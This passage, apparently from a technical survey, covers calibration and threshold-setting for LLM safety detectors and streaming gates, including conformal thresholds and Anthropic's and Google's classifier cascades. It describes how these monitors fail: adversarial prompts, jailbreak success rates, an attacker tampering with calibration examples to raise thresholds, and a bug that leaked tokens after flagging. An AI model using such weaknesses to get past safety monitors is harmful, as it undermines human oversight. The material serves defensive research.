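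Suppose a detector gives 500 responses a score of 0.1, and none of them is unsafe. It gives another 500 a score of 0.9, and 400 of them are unsafe. Its confidence in the predicted label is 0.9 every time, and it is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, so its ECE is zero. But its unsafe probability is off by 0.1 in both groups. An operator who stops the responses scored 0.9 would expect 50 false stops and get 100.

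Calculating ECE from the unsafe probability fixes this problem, but a detector that catches nothing can still have an ECE of zero. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a detector that labels every response "safe" with confidence 0.99 has an ECE of zero whether it is calculated from that confidence or from the unsafe probability of 0.01, which matches the base rate. A second detector that gives a score of 0.5 to 20 of every 1,000 responses, including all ten unsafe ones, and 0 to the rest also has an ECE of zero. The Brier score and log loss are both lower for the second detector, at 0.0050 and 0.014, than for the first, at 0.0099 and 0.056.

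Real detectors can show a similar pattern. Of the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful texts. Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and benign texts. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of benign texts, had an ECE of 3.0% on harmful texts and 73.0% on benign ones. These separate figures reflect which mistakes a model makes more than how well calibrated it is. Even perfect probabilities would look poorly calibrated within one class. If a detector correctly assigns a group of responses a 30% risk, each unsafe response in that group counts as a wrong "safe" label with confidence 0.7.

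### Nine detectors on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad study of calibration in safety detectors. Among the detectors they tested, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. ECE also varied widely between datasets. The original Llama-Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another, a set of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

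Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels a confidence between 90% and 100%. When confidence is nearly always close to 100%, ECE is close to the error rate. For example, a detector with an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 83% has an ECE of about 14%, close to its error rate of 17%. Much of the variation in ECE between such detectors may therefore reflect how often they are wrong.

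On adversarial prompts, written to evade safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. That F1 means at most 13.4% of the labels were wrong, and overconfidence alone can't push ECE above the error rate. If both figures describe the same predictions, most of the calibration error must come from correct labels with too little confidence. Lowering WildGuard's confidence, the usual remedy for overconfidence, would then make its scores on these prompts less accurate.

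Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on adversarial responses from Qwen and 37.3% on those from Koala, and Llama-Guard's ranged from 10.5% on Llama2 to 49.4% on Solar. Liu and colleagues suggest that detectors generalise poorly when trained on responses from a single model, but this can't fully explain the variation, because WildGuard was trained on responses from several. Some of the variation may be chance, because the groups were small enough for one detector to score an F1 of exactly 100% on Qwen's responses. Still, an operator who replaces the language model behind a chatbot should remeasure the detector's calibration.

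### Scoring a blank response

Liu and colleagues also tested whether detectors classify the response or just the prompt. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a single space, and ran three versions of Llama-Guard on the results. A blank response is safe whatever the user asked, but Llama-Guard3's average "safe" probability was 62.9% after safe prompts and only 16.4% after unsafe ones. The two earlier versions gave similar results. When the prompt was blank too, Llama-Guard3's "safe" probability was 98.8%, so the prompts were lowering it.

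This matters for a gate that starts checking at the first token, when the response is nearly blank. The present-risk score should be close to 0 at that point, but Llama-Guard3's average unsafe score was 0.37 even after safe prompts. For the average to be that high, at least 30 of the 100 safe prompts must have produced scores above 0.1. A gate with a threshold of 0.1 would stop all those responses before the user saw any text.

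The scores would not work as forecasts either. An average score of 0.84 after unsafe prompts would be accurate only if the writing model produced harmful text for 84% of them. If the model refuses 95% of such requests, the correct average would be 0.05. The detector cannot distinguish between these two models when its only input is a prompt and a space.

Newer detectors show the same tendency to different degrees. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe prompt. The unsafe prompt raised the average unsafe probability by 0.386 for Qwen3Guard, 0.206 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.138 for Llama Guard 4. Some increase may be justified, because the prompt can change what a reply means. But the average for NVIDIA's NemoGuard, one of the more accurate detectors in the study, changed by only 0.019. NemoGuard has separate instructions for judging prompts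 and responses, which probably keeps it from confusing the two tasks.

### Repairing scores after training

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides the logit z by a constant T:

p′ = σ(z / T).

Setting T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875. That value of T would exactly correct the detector from the previous section whose true logits were half the reported ones. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labeled examples. The scores stay in the same order and a score of 0.5 doesn't change, so a gate with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. Decisions may change if the threshold is 0.1 or 0.9.

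Contextual calibration needs no labeled examples. It assumes that a detector's answer to a blank text reveals a general bias towards one label. It therefore divides the probability of each label by the probability that the label receives for a blank text, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p′(label) ∝ p(label | text) / p(label | blank).

Batch calibration uses the same formula as contextual calibration, but replaces the blank text's probabilities with the average over a batch of unlabeled texts. A text with the average score therefore ends up at 0.5, whereas contextual calibration gives 0.5 to a text that scores the same as the blank.

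Liu and colleagues tried all three repairs. The table gives the average ECE on responses for five of their detectors, and the "safe" probability each gave when both prompt and response were blank.

| Detector | "Safe" for a blank | No repair | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 29.4% | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% | 23.3% |
| WildGuard | 77.7% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.6% |
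| MD-Judge | 89.3% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 91.7% | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 98.8% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |

Most of the improvements are only a few points, and MD-Judge, the best-calibrated detector to begin with, got worse under every repair.

The column for blank texts helps explain why contextual calibration did so much damage. A blank exchange really is safe, so Llama-Guard3 is right to give it a 98.8% chance of being safe, but contextual calibration treats that confidence as a bias. It rescales the scores so that the blank's unsafe score of 0.012 becomes 0.5, which raises a response's score of 0.05 to 0.81. Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave the blank only a 29.4% chance of being safe, which is a real bias, and correcting it helped.

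On prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average ECE of five of the six detectors, usually by about three points or less, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard had rated a blank prompt 99.5% safe, so the correction pushed almost everything towards "unsafe". Its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests, where "unsafe" is the right answer, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

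Batch calibration works badly when one label is much more common than the other. It raised WildGuard's ECE on the HarmBench requests from 6.3% to 30.6%, because it corrected for the high average score as if it were a bias towards "unsafe". In live traffic, it would make the probabilities too high if most responses are safe. With an average score of 0.02, for example, it would give a response that scores 0.02 a 50% probability of being unsafe.

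Temperature scaling is less risky, but the examples used to choose T have to resemble the texts the detector will judge. Liu and colleagues chose T on XSTest, a small set of prompts that includes harmless ones that look dangerous, and used it for every dataset. Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but its average over all the prompt datasets fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. Hu chose T on half of a pooled collection and tested it on the other half, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six models were very overconfident. The close match between the two halves probably explains much of the difference in results, though Hu's models were general-purpose and may have been easier to improve.

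Platt scaling adds a constant to the logit as well as rescaling it:

p′ = σ(az + b).

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b set to 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. The constant b lets Platt scaling correct for a different base rate, which temperature scaling cannot do. Lowering the odds by a factor of 99, as in the earlier example, means subtracting ln 99, or about 4.6, from every logit.

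Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Suppose four equally large groups of responses, ordered from lowest to highest scores, have unsafe shares of 0.05, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.70. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both a probability of 0.25. It needs more labeled examples than methods that assume a particular formula, especially at high scores, where live traffic has few.

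None of these methods helps a detector distinguish a harmful response from a harmless one with the same score. An operator can skip the repair and use conformal methods to set the threshold directly from labeled examples.

### Measurements of newer detectors

Detectors released since Liu and colleagues' study are not clearly better calibrated. Lek and colleagues compared 13 detectors, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets of prompts and responses. These are the averages for six of the detectors.

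| Detector | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor on all three measures. Granite Guardian had a higher ECE than WildGuard but a much lower log loss. This suggests that Granite Guardian made fewer extremely confident mistakes, a difference an operator would miss by looking only at ECE.

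LLaDA-Guard had the best averages. Instead of predicting a label from the text, it hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. Its logit is

z = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe).

If both labels are equally common, the sigmoid of z is the probability that the text is unsafe, so the scores still need a base-rate correction in live traffic. By default, the detector hides three different selections of words under each assumption, so one check takes six evaluations of the text. When Lek and colleagues used the same model to predict labels directly, it detected unsafe text less well. They didn't report calibration for this version, so it is unclear how much of the better calibration comes from the reconstruction method.

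Dedicated detectors seem to be better calibrated than general-purpose language models. On datasets without known overlap with the detectors' training data, Hu measured an average ECE of 13% for four dedicated detectors and 20.5% for the general models. Na's ResponseGuard did much better than either group, with an ECE of 4.3%, and applying a single temperature reduced this to 1.5%. It calculates one score directly from the prompt and response, without writing a label or any reasoning.

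Figures from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same detector and dataset. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.5% and an F1 score of 78.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, while Lek and colleagues report 28.8% and 66.1%. Lek and colleagues used a strict mode that counts Qwen3Guard's intermediate label, "controversial", as unsafe, and Pham and colleagues may have handled it differently. The selection of examples also matters. Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 25.3% for Llama Guard 3 on Safe-RLHF, while Lek and colleagues, who kept only prompts with both a safe and an unsafe response, report 7.4%.

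### Training for calibration

Liu and colleagues studied only repairs made after training. Some later work instead tries to improve the probabilities during training. Pham and colleagues did this with 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation or a record of an AI agent using tools. The detector should be about equally confident about a case in every format.

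For each version of a case, let c be the detector's confidence in its chosen label, and let r be the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions of the same case. The training penalty is

0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)².

If c is 0.98 and r is 0.60, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.33², or about 0.022. If the values are swapped, the penalty is half as large. Pham and colleagues chose these weights because a person can review a case when the detector is underconfident, whereas overconfidence leads to automatic mistakes.

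The detector had an average ECE of 7.9% on agent records in a new format and on safety policies that were not part of its training, compared with 30.0% for a version trained without the penalty. F1 hardly changed on two of the three datasets and fell by two points on the third. Temperature scaling lowered ECE only to 18.5%, perhaps because the examples used to choose the temperature did not resemble the test material. Thermometer, which trains a second model to choose the temperature, reached 10.3%.

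The penalty also made a confidence threshold transfer better to new datasets. Pham and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would decide at least 80% of development cases by itself and send the rest for review. On the new datasets, the version without the penalty decided only 34% to 42% of cases, while the version with it decided 73% to 78%. However, the version with the penalty was wrong more often on the cases it decided, because they included many harder ones.

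The benefit did not extend to familiar, ordinary prompts and responses, where the average ECE differed by only 0.04 points from that of Pham and colleagues' original detector. The penalty also makes confidence match the detector's own probabilities on other versions of a case, rather than how often its answers are correct. If the detector has memorised the training cases, r will be close to 1 and the penalty will barely limit its confidence.

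Training for another purpose can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained detectors to respond consistently to paraphrases and found that they were calibrated at least as well as the original detectors after temperature scaling.

### From complete texts to prefixes

These studies measured calibration on complete texts, but a streaming gate acts on unfinished ones. *ProbGuard* (2026) is an exception: it estimates risk from response prefixes and compares the estimates with targets its developers constructed. Scores can change abruptly as text arrives. When Lek and colleagues revealed prompts a tenth at a time, several detectors' unsafe scores jumped from low to near certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", sometimes in harmless prompts.

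ResponseGuard has a good ECE on complete texts, but it interrupted 28.5% of benign answers when Na ran it after every sentence with a threshold of 0.5. As with Li and colleagues' detector, the cause could be repeated checking, poor scores on unfinished text, or both. To find out, a developer would have to measure calibration on prefixes, and any repair would need prefixes labeled by whether they were already unsafe.

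## Setting the threshold on real traffic

Operators usually decide what rate of false stops they can tolerate, run the detector over harmless traffic, and choose the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. A tolerance of 0.1% allows one false stop per 1,000 harmless responses. Operators rarely derive the threshold from how bad a miss is compared with a false stop. The usual method works even with badly calibrated scores, as long as higher scores tend to mean greater risk. It also needs no unsafe examples, which are scarce in ordinary traffic. However, operators must test the chosen threshold afterwards to learn how many unsafe responses get through.

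### One score for each response

Because false alarms accumulate over a response, the tolerance has to apply to whole responses, not single tokens. The operator therefore needs to score each response by the highest threshold at which the gate would have stopped it. This score depends on the gate's rule. The last column gives the score for a short response whose token scores are 0.1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

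| The gate stops when | Score to rank | Example |
|---|---|---|
| one score reaches the threshold | highest token score | 0.80 |
| two scores in a row reach it | highest value that two neighbouring tokens both reach | 0.60 |
| the average of the last two scores reaches it | highest two-token average | 0.65 |
| three scores in total reach it | third-highest token score | 0.60 |

Longer texts have more chances to reach a high score, so the harmless sample must contain the same mix of lengths as live traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind chose thresholds for several probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe, which used the highest value of a moving average, wrongly flagged 1.0% of short prompts and 13.6% of long ones. Another, which added up the highest values from several parts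 of the probe, wrongly flagged 1.9% and 44.0%. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt had only 0.5% false positives but missed 99% of the attacks placed in long prompts. A probe that used the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens kept both error rates low, with 1.2% false positives and 3.0% misses. Few responses are nearly this long, but a threshold chosen on 100-token answers could still cause many false stops on 2,000-token ones.

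The sample must also contain only complete responses. If a gate is already running, operators can't know how high the scores of the responses it stopped would have gone. They can avoid this with a shadow deployment, in which the detector scores live traffic but the gate takes no action.

Someone must also remove the unsafe responses from the sample. Suppose an operator collects 10,000 responses without checking them, and 100 are unsafe. A tolerance of 0.1% allows ten stops in this sample, so the threshold would miss at least 90 unsafe responses even if the detector scored all 100 above every safe one. Reviewers don't need to read all 10,000 responses, because only the highest-scoring ones affect the threshold. They can start with the highest score and work down until they have found enough harmless responses to set it.

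### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold from ranked examples so that the false stop rate has a guaranteed limit. Suppose an operator has 999 harmless responses and a target false stop rate of 1%. The operator sorts their scores and uses the 990th smallest as the threshold, and the gate stops a new response only if its score is higher than the threshold.

If the new response is harmless and comes from the same traffic, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible positions among the 999. Ten of those positions are above the 990th score, so the chance of a false stop is 10/1,000, or 1%. With n harmless responses and a target of α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

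k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 harmless examples and a target of 0.1%, k is 999, so the gate stops only responses that score higher than every example. With 998 examples, even this rule would stop a harmless response with probability 1/999, slightly above the target. The operator therefore needs at least 999 harmless responses for a target of 0.1%, and at least 9,999 for 0.01%.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, express the same rule as a p-value:

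p = (1 + number of harmless examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The gate acts if a response's p-value is at most α. If four of the 999 harmless examples score at least as high as a new response, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. This means that harmless responses rarely score this high. It does not mean that the response has a 0.5% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how unsafe responses score and how common they are, which the p-value doesn't measure.

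The guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the scores, as long as the old and new harmless responses are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new response could just as well have been any of the 999. The operator must also finish training the detector and fix the gate's rule before collecting the scores.

The promised 1% false stop rate is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. For any one sample of 999, there is a 95% chance that the real rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With a target of 0.1%, the cut-off depends on a single extreme response, and there is a 5% chance that the real rate is above 0.3%. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 1% can use the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th. This halves the average false stop rate to 0.5% but causes more misses.

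Bista and colleagues measured this variation by repeatedly choosing a threshold from part of their data, with a target false positive rate of 1%. The standard deviation of the false positive rate was 0.6 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend that operators collect at least 1,000 harmless examples and have people review every case until then.

### What the guarantee leaves out

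A detector that scores responses at random still satisfies the guarantee on false stops. With a target of 1%, it stops 1% of harmless responses and 1% of unsafe ones. The operator therefore has to measure recall separately.

The average can also hide large differences between topics. If 5% of harmless responses are about chemistry, and the gate stops 15% of those but only 0.26% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.26%, or about 1%.

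Separate thresholds can fix this if the gate can tell which group a response belongs to. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for AI agents that call software tools. Each field in a tool call has a role, and each role has its own threshold and its own limit on how often rule-breaking fields may get through. The same minimum sample size applies to every group, so ten groups with a target of 0.1% need at least 999 examples each. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* pools the roles that can't be certified individually into one high-risk group, which has only a shared guarantee.

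Disguising an unsafe response lowers recall but doesn't change how harmless responses score, so the false stop rate stays the same and the guarantee still holds. Bista and colleagues point out that an attacker can break the guarantee by tampering with the harmless examples. For example, they could send many odd but harmless requests that score very high, which would raise the threshold the next time the operator sets it.

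There is also a limit on what any threshold can achieve when the operator cares about the text users see. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies systems that withhold doubtful outputs so that the average risk of the remaining ones stays below a target α. If the average risk of all outputs is μ and μ is above α, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

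of them. Suppose 3% of a model's responses are unsafe and the operator wants at most 1% of the displayed responses to be unsafe. The gate then has to stop at least 0.02 / 0.99, or about 2.0%, of all responses, even with a perfect detector. A total stop rate of 0.1% would be incompatible with this goal. Real detectors have to stop more, because some of their stops fall on safe responses.

### Detectors with only ten possible scores

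Bista and colleagues tested conformal thresholds on three detectors with a target false positive rate of 1%. One was BERT, a small language model they trained for the task. The other two were older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they asked for a probability. Across almost 40,000 texts, BERT gave 1,176 different scores. Claude gave only 11 and GPT-4o only 10, because both tended to output round numbers such as 0.7 and 0.95.

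| Detector | False positives, ordinary threshold | False positives, conformal | Recall, ordinary threshold | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.938 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.887 | 0.564 |

The ordinary thresholds came from a separate validation set. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression didn't change the results for Claude and GPT-4o, because neither method can separate texts that have the same score. A conformal threshold can't either, since it can only choose which of the ten or so score levels to act on. No level let GPT-4o flag close to 1% of legitimate texts. It flagged 1.5% at one level and 0.1% at the next, where recall was far lower. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this purpose.

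The improvement for Claude probably had more to do with tied scores than with conformal methods. A threshold that flags 4.0% of legitimate texts in the test set should flag about 68 of the 1,705 in the validation set, where the target allowed only 17. Chance can't plausibly explain such a gap if the two sets are similar. More likely, the ordinary threshold fell on a score that many texts shared, and the detector flagged all of them. Counting the flagged validation texts would probably have revealed the problem without any conformal method. For BERT, which had few ties, the two approaches gave nearly the same result.

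Finer scores helped more. Bista and colleagues had GPT-4o score each text three times with some randomness and averaged the results, which raised the number of distinct scores from 33 for a single random run to 105. Conformal recall rose from 0.285 to 0.732 while the false positive rate stayed at 0.5%. Breaking ties at random gave a recall of 0.800, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, so the same text could pass once and fail the next time.

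The texts were all emails, and the task was to detect phishing and spam. The collections differ so much in style that a simple classifier could identify an email's collection with 97.7% accuracy, so the high recall may partly reflect differences between collections. Coarse scores should cause the same problem in safety filters, because the problem is purely arithmetical. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same plateaus on mathematics problems when models stated their confidence in words. Probes are much less prone to this problem because their logits vary continuously.

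### Certifying a prompt when there is no score

Some detectors give no score. An operator may ask a general-purpose model to answer "block" or "allow", and many companies don't reveal the probabilities behind the answer. In that case, the operator can adjust only the instructions. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) treats each set of instructions as a possible operating point and limits the share of attacks that the set misses.

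The simpler method writes several candidate prompts using training data, then tests each one on a separate set of attacks. It calculates an upper limit on each candidate's true miss rate, allowing for sampling error. It then picks the candidate that lets through the most harmless requests among those whose upper limit is below the target. If none qualifies, it returns no prompt.

Testing more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so each candidate needs more evidence to qualify. With a target miss rate of 5% and 95% confidence, a single candidate qualifies if it catches all of 59 attacks, because a candidate with a real miss rate of 5% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.049). With ten candidates, the limit on each one's chance of passing by luck drops to 0.5%, so each must catch all of 104 attacks.

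A second method rewrites the prompt in response to test results. This could tailor the prompt to the test attacks, which would invalidate the guarantee, so the method reveals only limited information about each result. Jawad and colleagues report that the selected prompts stayed within the target on new test data from four datasets, which cover attacks such as hidden instructions and attempts to extract confidential information.

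Here the guarantee limits misses but not false stops. It is also harder to rely on than a limit on false stops, because attackers look for prompts unlike those in the operator's collection, while ordinary users have no reason to change their behaviour. The experiments judged complete inputs, but a streaming gate could use the same method if the operator counted a whole response as missed when none of its checks triggered a stop.

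### Operating points at Anthropic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. It has one detector for the user's prompt and another that scores the response at every token. The system is meant to stop jailbreaks on subjects such as chemical weapons. Jailbreaks are prompting techniques that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Anthropic prioritised robustness in an early version, which refused about 44% of the traffic on its Claude.ai chatbot.

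For an improved version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of the two thresholds and kept the one that blocked the most attacks within three limits on refusals of harmless material. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the limits were 0.5 percentage points of additional refusals for longer conversations and 5% for single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, refusals could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

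This system blocked more than 95% of a large set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without the detectors, and needed 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations, so sampling error alone is roughly 0.2 points in either direction. The increase was larger for chemistry questions. Under a broader policy that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same methods refused about 1.74% of traffic.

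A threshold is useful only if the application stops the response when the score crosses it. During Anthropic's tests of the early version, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the detector had flagged a response. One participant's apparent success against the system depended on this error.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares later designs, several of which Anthropic set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. One is a single detector that reads the response together with the prompt. Another screens everything with a small detector and checks suspicious cases with a larger one. The final design uses a probe for the screening.

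| Design | Refusals in production | Computing cost, compared with the earlier design | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate detectors for prompt and response | 0.073% | 100% | 0.019 |
| One detector for prompt and response together | 0.038% | 150% | 0.009 |
| Small detector, then larger one | 0.036% | 28% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then detector | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.005 |

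The top two designs were both set to 0.1% on WildChat, but one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other. A public dataset is a useful starting point for setting a threshold, but the operator still has to measure the result on its own traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The new design probably accounts for less than half of that difference, because the earlier design refused only 0.073% after Anthropic retrained it and set its thresholds on WildChat. The evidence on misses is also limited. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the earlier design's rate, they would have expected about 3.7, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

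### Screening first and checking later

Sending only some responses to the larger detector saves computation. In the design with two detectors, the small one uses about a third as much computation as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the large detector would need three units of computation to check everything, the small one uses one unit and the large one 0.3. The small detector therefore accounts for about 77% of the total, and replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that share. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% in computation.

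Unlike the threshold that stops responses, the screening threshold only decides which responses get a second check. A false alarm at this stage adds only one extra check, while an unsafe response that the probe misses never reaches the second detector. Anthropic therefore set the small detector's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks rather than to limit false positives. In the final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so it let through about 99 of every 100 escalated cases. If screening catches 95% of unsafe responses and the second stage catches 90% of those, the system's recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

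An operator can still use a conformal threshold for the whole system. To do this, the operator ranks escalated responses by their highest final score and places responses that were never escalated below them.

After escalation, Anthropic's system doesn't discard the probe's opinion. It combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × detector logit.

Averaging the two sets of logits requires comparable scales, since an overconfident probe would otherwise have more influence than its weight suggests. The scales wouldn't have to match if each stage applied its own threshold to its own logits.

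Routing adds another complication when the same threshold applies to escalated and non-escalated responses. In one of Anthropic's experiments, non-escalated responses kept the probe's score, while escalated ones received the average of the probe's and detector's scores. If the detector's logits are generally lower than the probe's, escalation lowers a response's score even without evidence that the response is safer. An escalated response can then score lower than a less suspicious one scored only by the probe.

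One solution is to use logistic regression to fit the two weights and a constant to labeled examples, which extends Platt scaling to two scores. The examples should come from escalated traffic, because the probe's scores are distributed differently there. Combining scores doesn't always help much. When Kotte used logistic regression to combine confidence scores for structured outputs, the average AUC improved by only 0.004. Anthropic found a much larger benefit, probably because its probe and detector tended to make different mistakes. However, it chose the weights for that comparison on the same attacks it used for testing, so the reported gain may be somewhat too large.

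### Probes in Gemini

Google has also deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the research behind them, which covers prompts and not responses. Google DeepMind chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false positive rate for ordinary requests and 5 on the miss rate. Because attacks are rare, one missed attack changes the miss rate much more than one false alarm changes the false positive rate. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a missed attack adds about 100 times as much to the weighted sum as a false alarm.

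The study also tested a cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Unlike Anthropic's system, it can flag a prompt on the probe's score alone. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI has instead used a fast first-stage detector that only identifies the topic, such as biology, and sends matching conversations to a stronger detector.

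### Noticing when the threshold is out of date

A threshold may become wrong over time as users bring new subjects and the operator changes the product. Bista and colleagues show that if the distribution of harmless traffic shifts by ε, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event, the false positive rate can rise from α to at most α + ε. A shift of one percentage point is minor for a target of 5%, but it could turn a rate of 0.1% into 1.1%, eleven times the target. In their test, BERT's false positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1% when they set the threshold on one collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another.

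The share of responses that the gate stops is the easiest figure to watch, but operators need a lot of traffic to detect a change in it. At a stop rate of 0.05%, one million responses produce about 500 stops, and chance typically moves that number by about 22, so a rise to 600 is a clear signal. With 10,000 responses, the gate makes about five stops, and the operator can't distinguish a 20% increase from luck. The escalation rate is more informative for a small service, since a rate of 5.5% produces 550 escalations from the same 10,000 responses. Operators can also check what share of new responses score above the level that 10% of harmless examples exceeded. If 14% now do, harmless traffic has probably changed, although the highest scores can shift without visibly changing this share.

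None of these figures shows whether the additional stops are mistakes. A wave of attacks also raises the stop rate, and in that case the gate is working correctly. Someone has to review a sample of stopped responses. The model has to finish those responses without showing them to the user, because reviewers need the complete text to tell whether a response would have stayed safe. They also need a sample of responses that passed, or the operator won't notice an increase in misses.

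Some changes call for a new threshold even if no warning has appeared. Bista and colleagues recommend collecting fresh harmless examples and rescoring them after every update to the detector or its instructions. A streaming gate also needs this after a change to the writing model, smoothing window or checking interval, or an increase in the response length limit, since all of these can change the highest score in a response. Retraining either part of a two-stage system means setting the weights and both thresholds again.

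Software can also adjust the threshold continuously. After each reviewed harmless response, it raises the threshold slightly if the gate stopped that response and lowers it by a much smaller amount if the gate let it pass. Kotte tested a related method on structured outputs. When the data changed gradually, fixed thresholds exceeded the risk target in 15 of 25 tests and adaptive ones in one. When Kotte moved the system to an entirely different dataset, both kinds failed in 14 of 16 tests. The average risk on the new datasets was at least 40%, so meeting the 10% target would have required withholding at least a third of the outputs.

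Kotte also proves that a system can't guarantee a limit on its risk under arbitrary change if it receives outcomes only for the outputs it releases. A monitor that received every outcome met the target in all 16 tests, but it needs a way to check each output, which a safety filter's operator usually lacks.

Automatically adjusting the threshold to keep a constant stop rate over all traffic is dangerous. Suppose the software keeps total stops at 0.1% of responses and an attack makes 0.5% of responses unsafe. The software would raise the threshold during the attack and let through at least four out of five unsafe responses. The adjustment therefore has to use only responses that reviewers have confirmed as harmless.

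## Labels that mark where unsafe content starts

A safe response has no unsafe prefix, so when reviewers label a whole response safe, that label also applies to every prefix. Unsafe responses take more work because someone has to decide where each one became unsafe.

### Four ways to label one response

Suppose the fourth sentence of the pesticide response only tells the reader to wait an hour and repeat the previous step. Annotators could give the whole response one label, mark individual tokens, judge each sentence on its own, or judge the prefix ending with each sentence.

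| Type of label | Sentence 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole response | – | – | – | – | unsafe |
| Per token (number marked, of 20) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Per sentence, read alone | safe | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| Per prefix, up to and including this sentence | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

The response-level label shows that the gate should have stopped the response, but not where. It is a suitable target for a forecast score, which predicts how the response will end. It is misleading as a target for a present-risk score, because copying it to every token labels 40 harmless tokens about farming and the law as unsafe.

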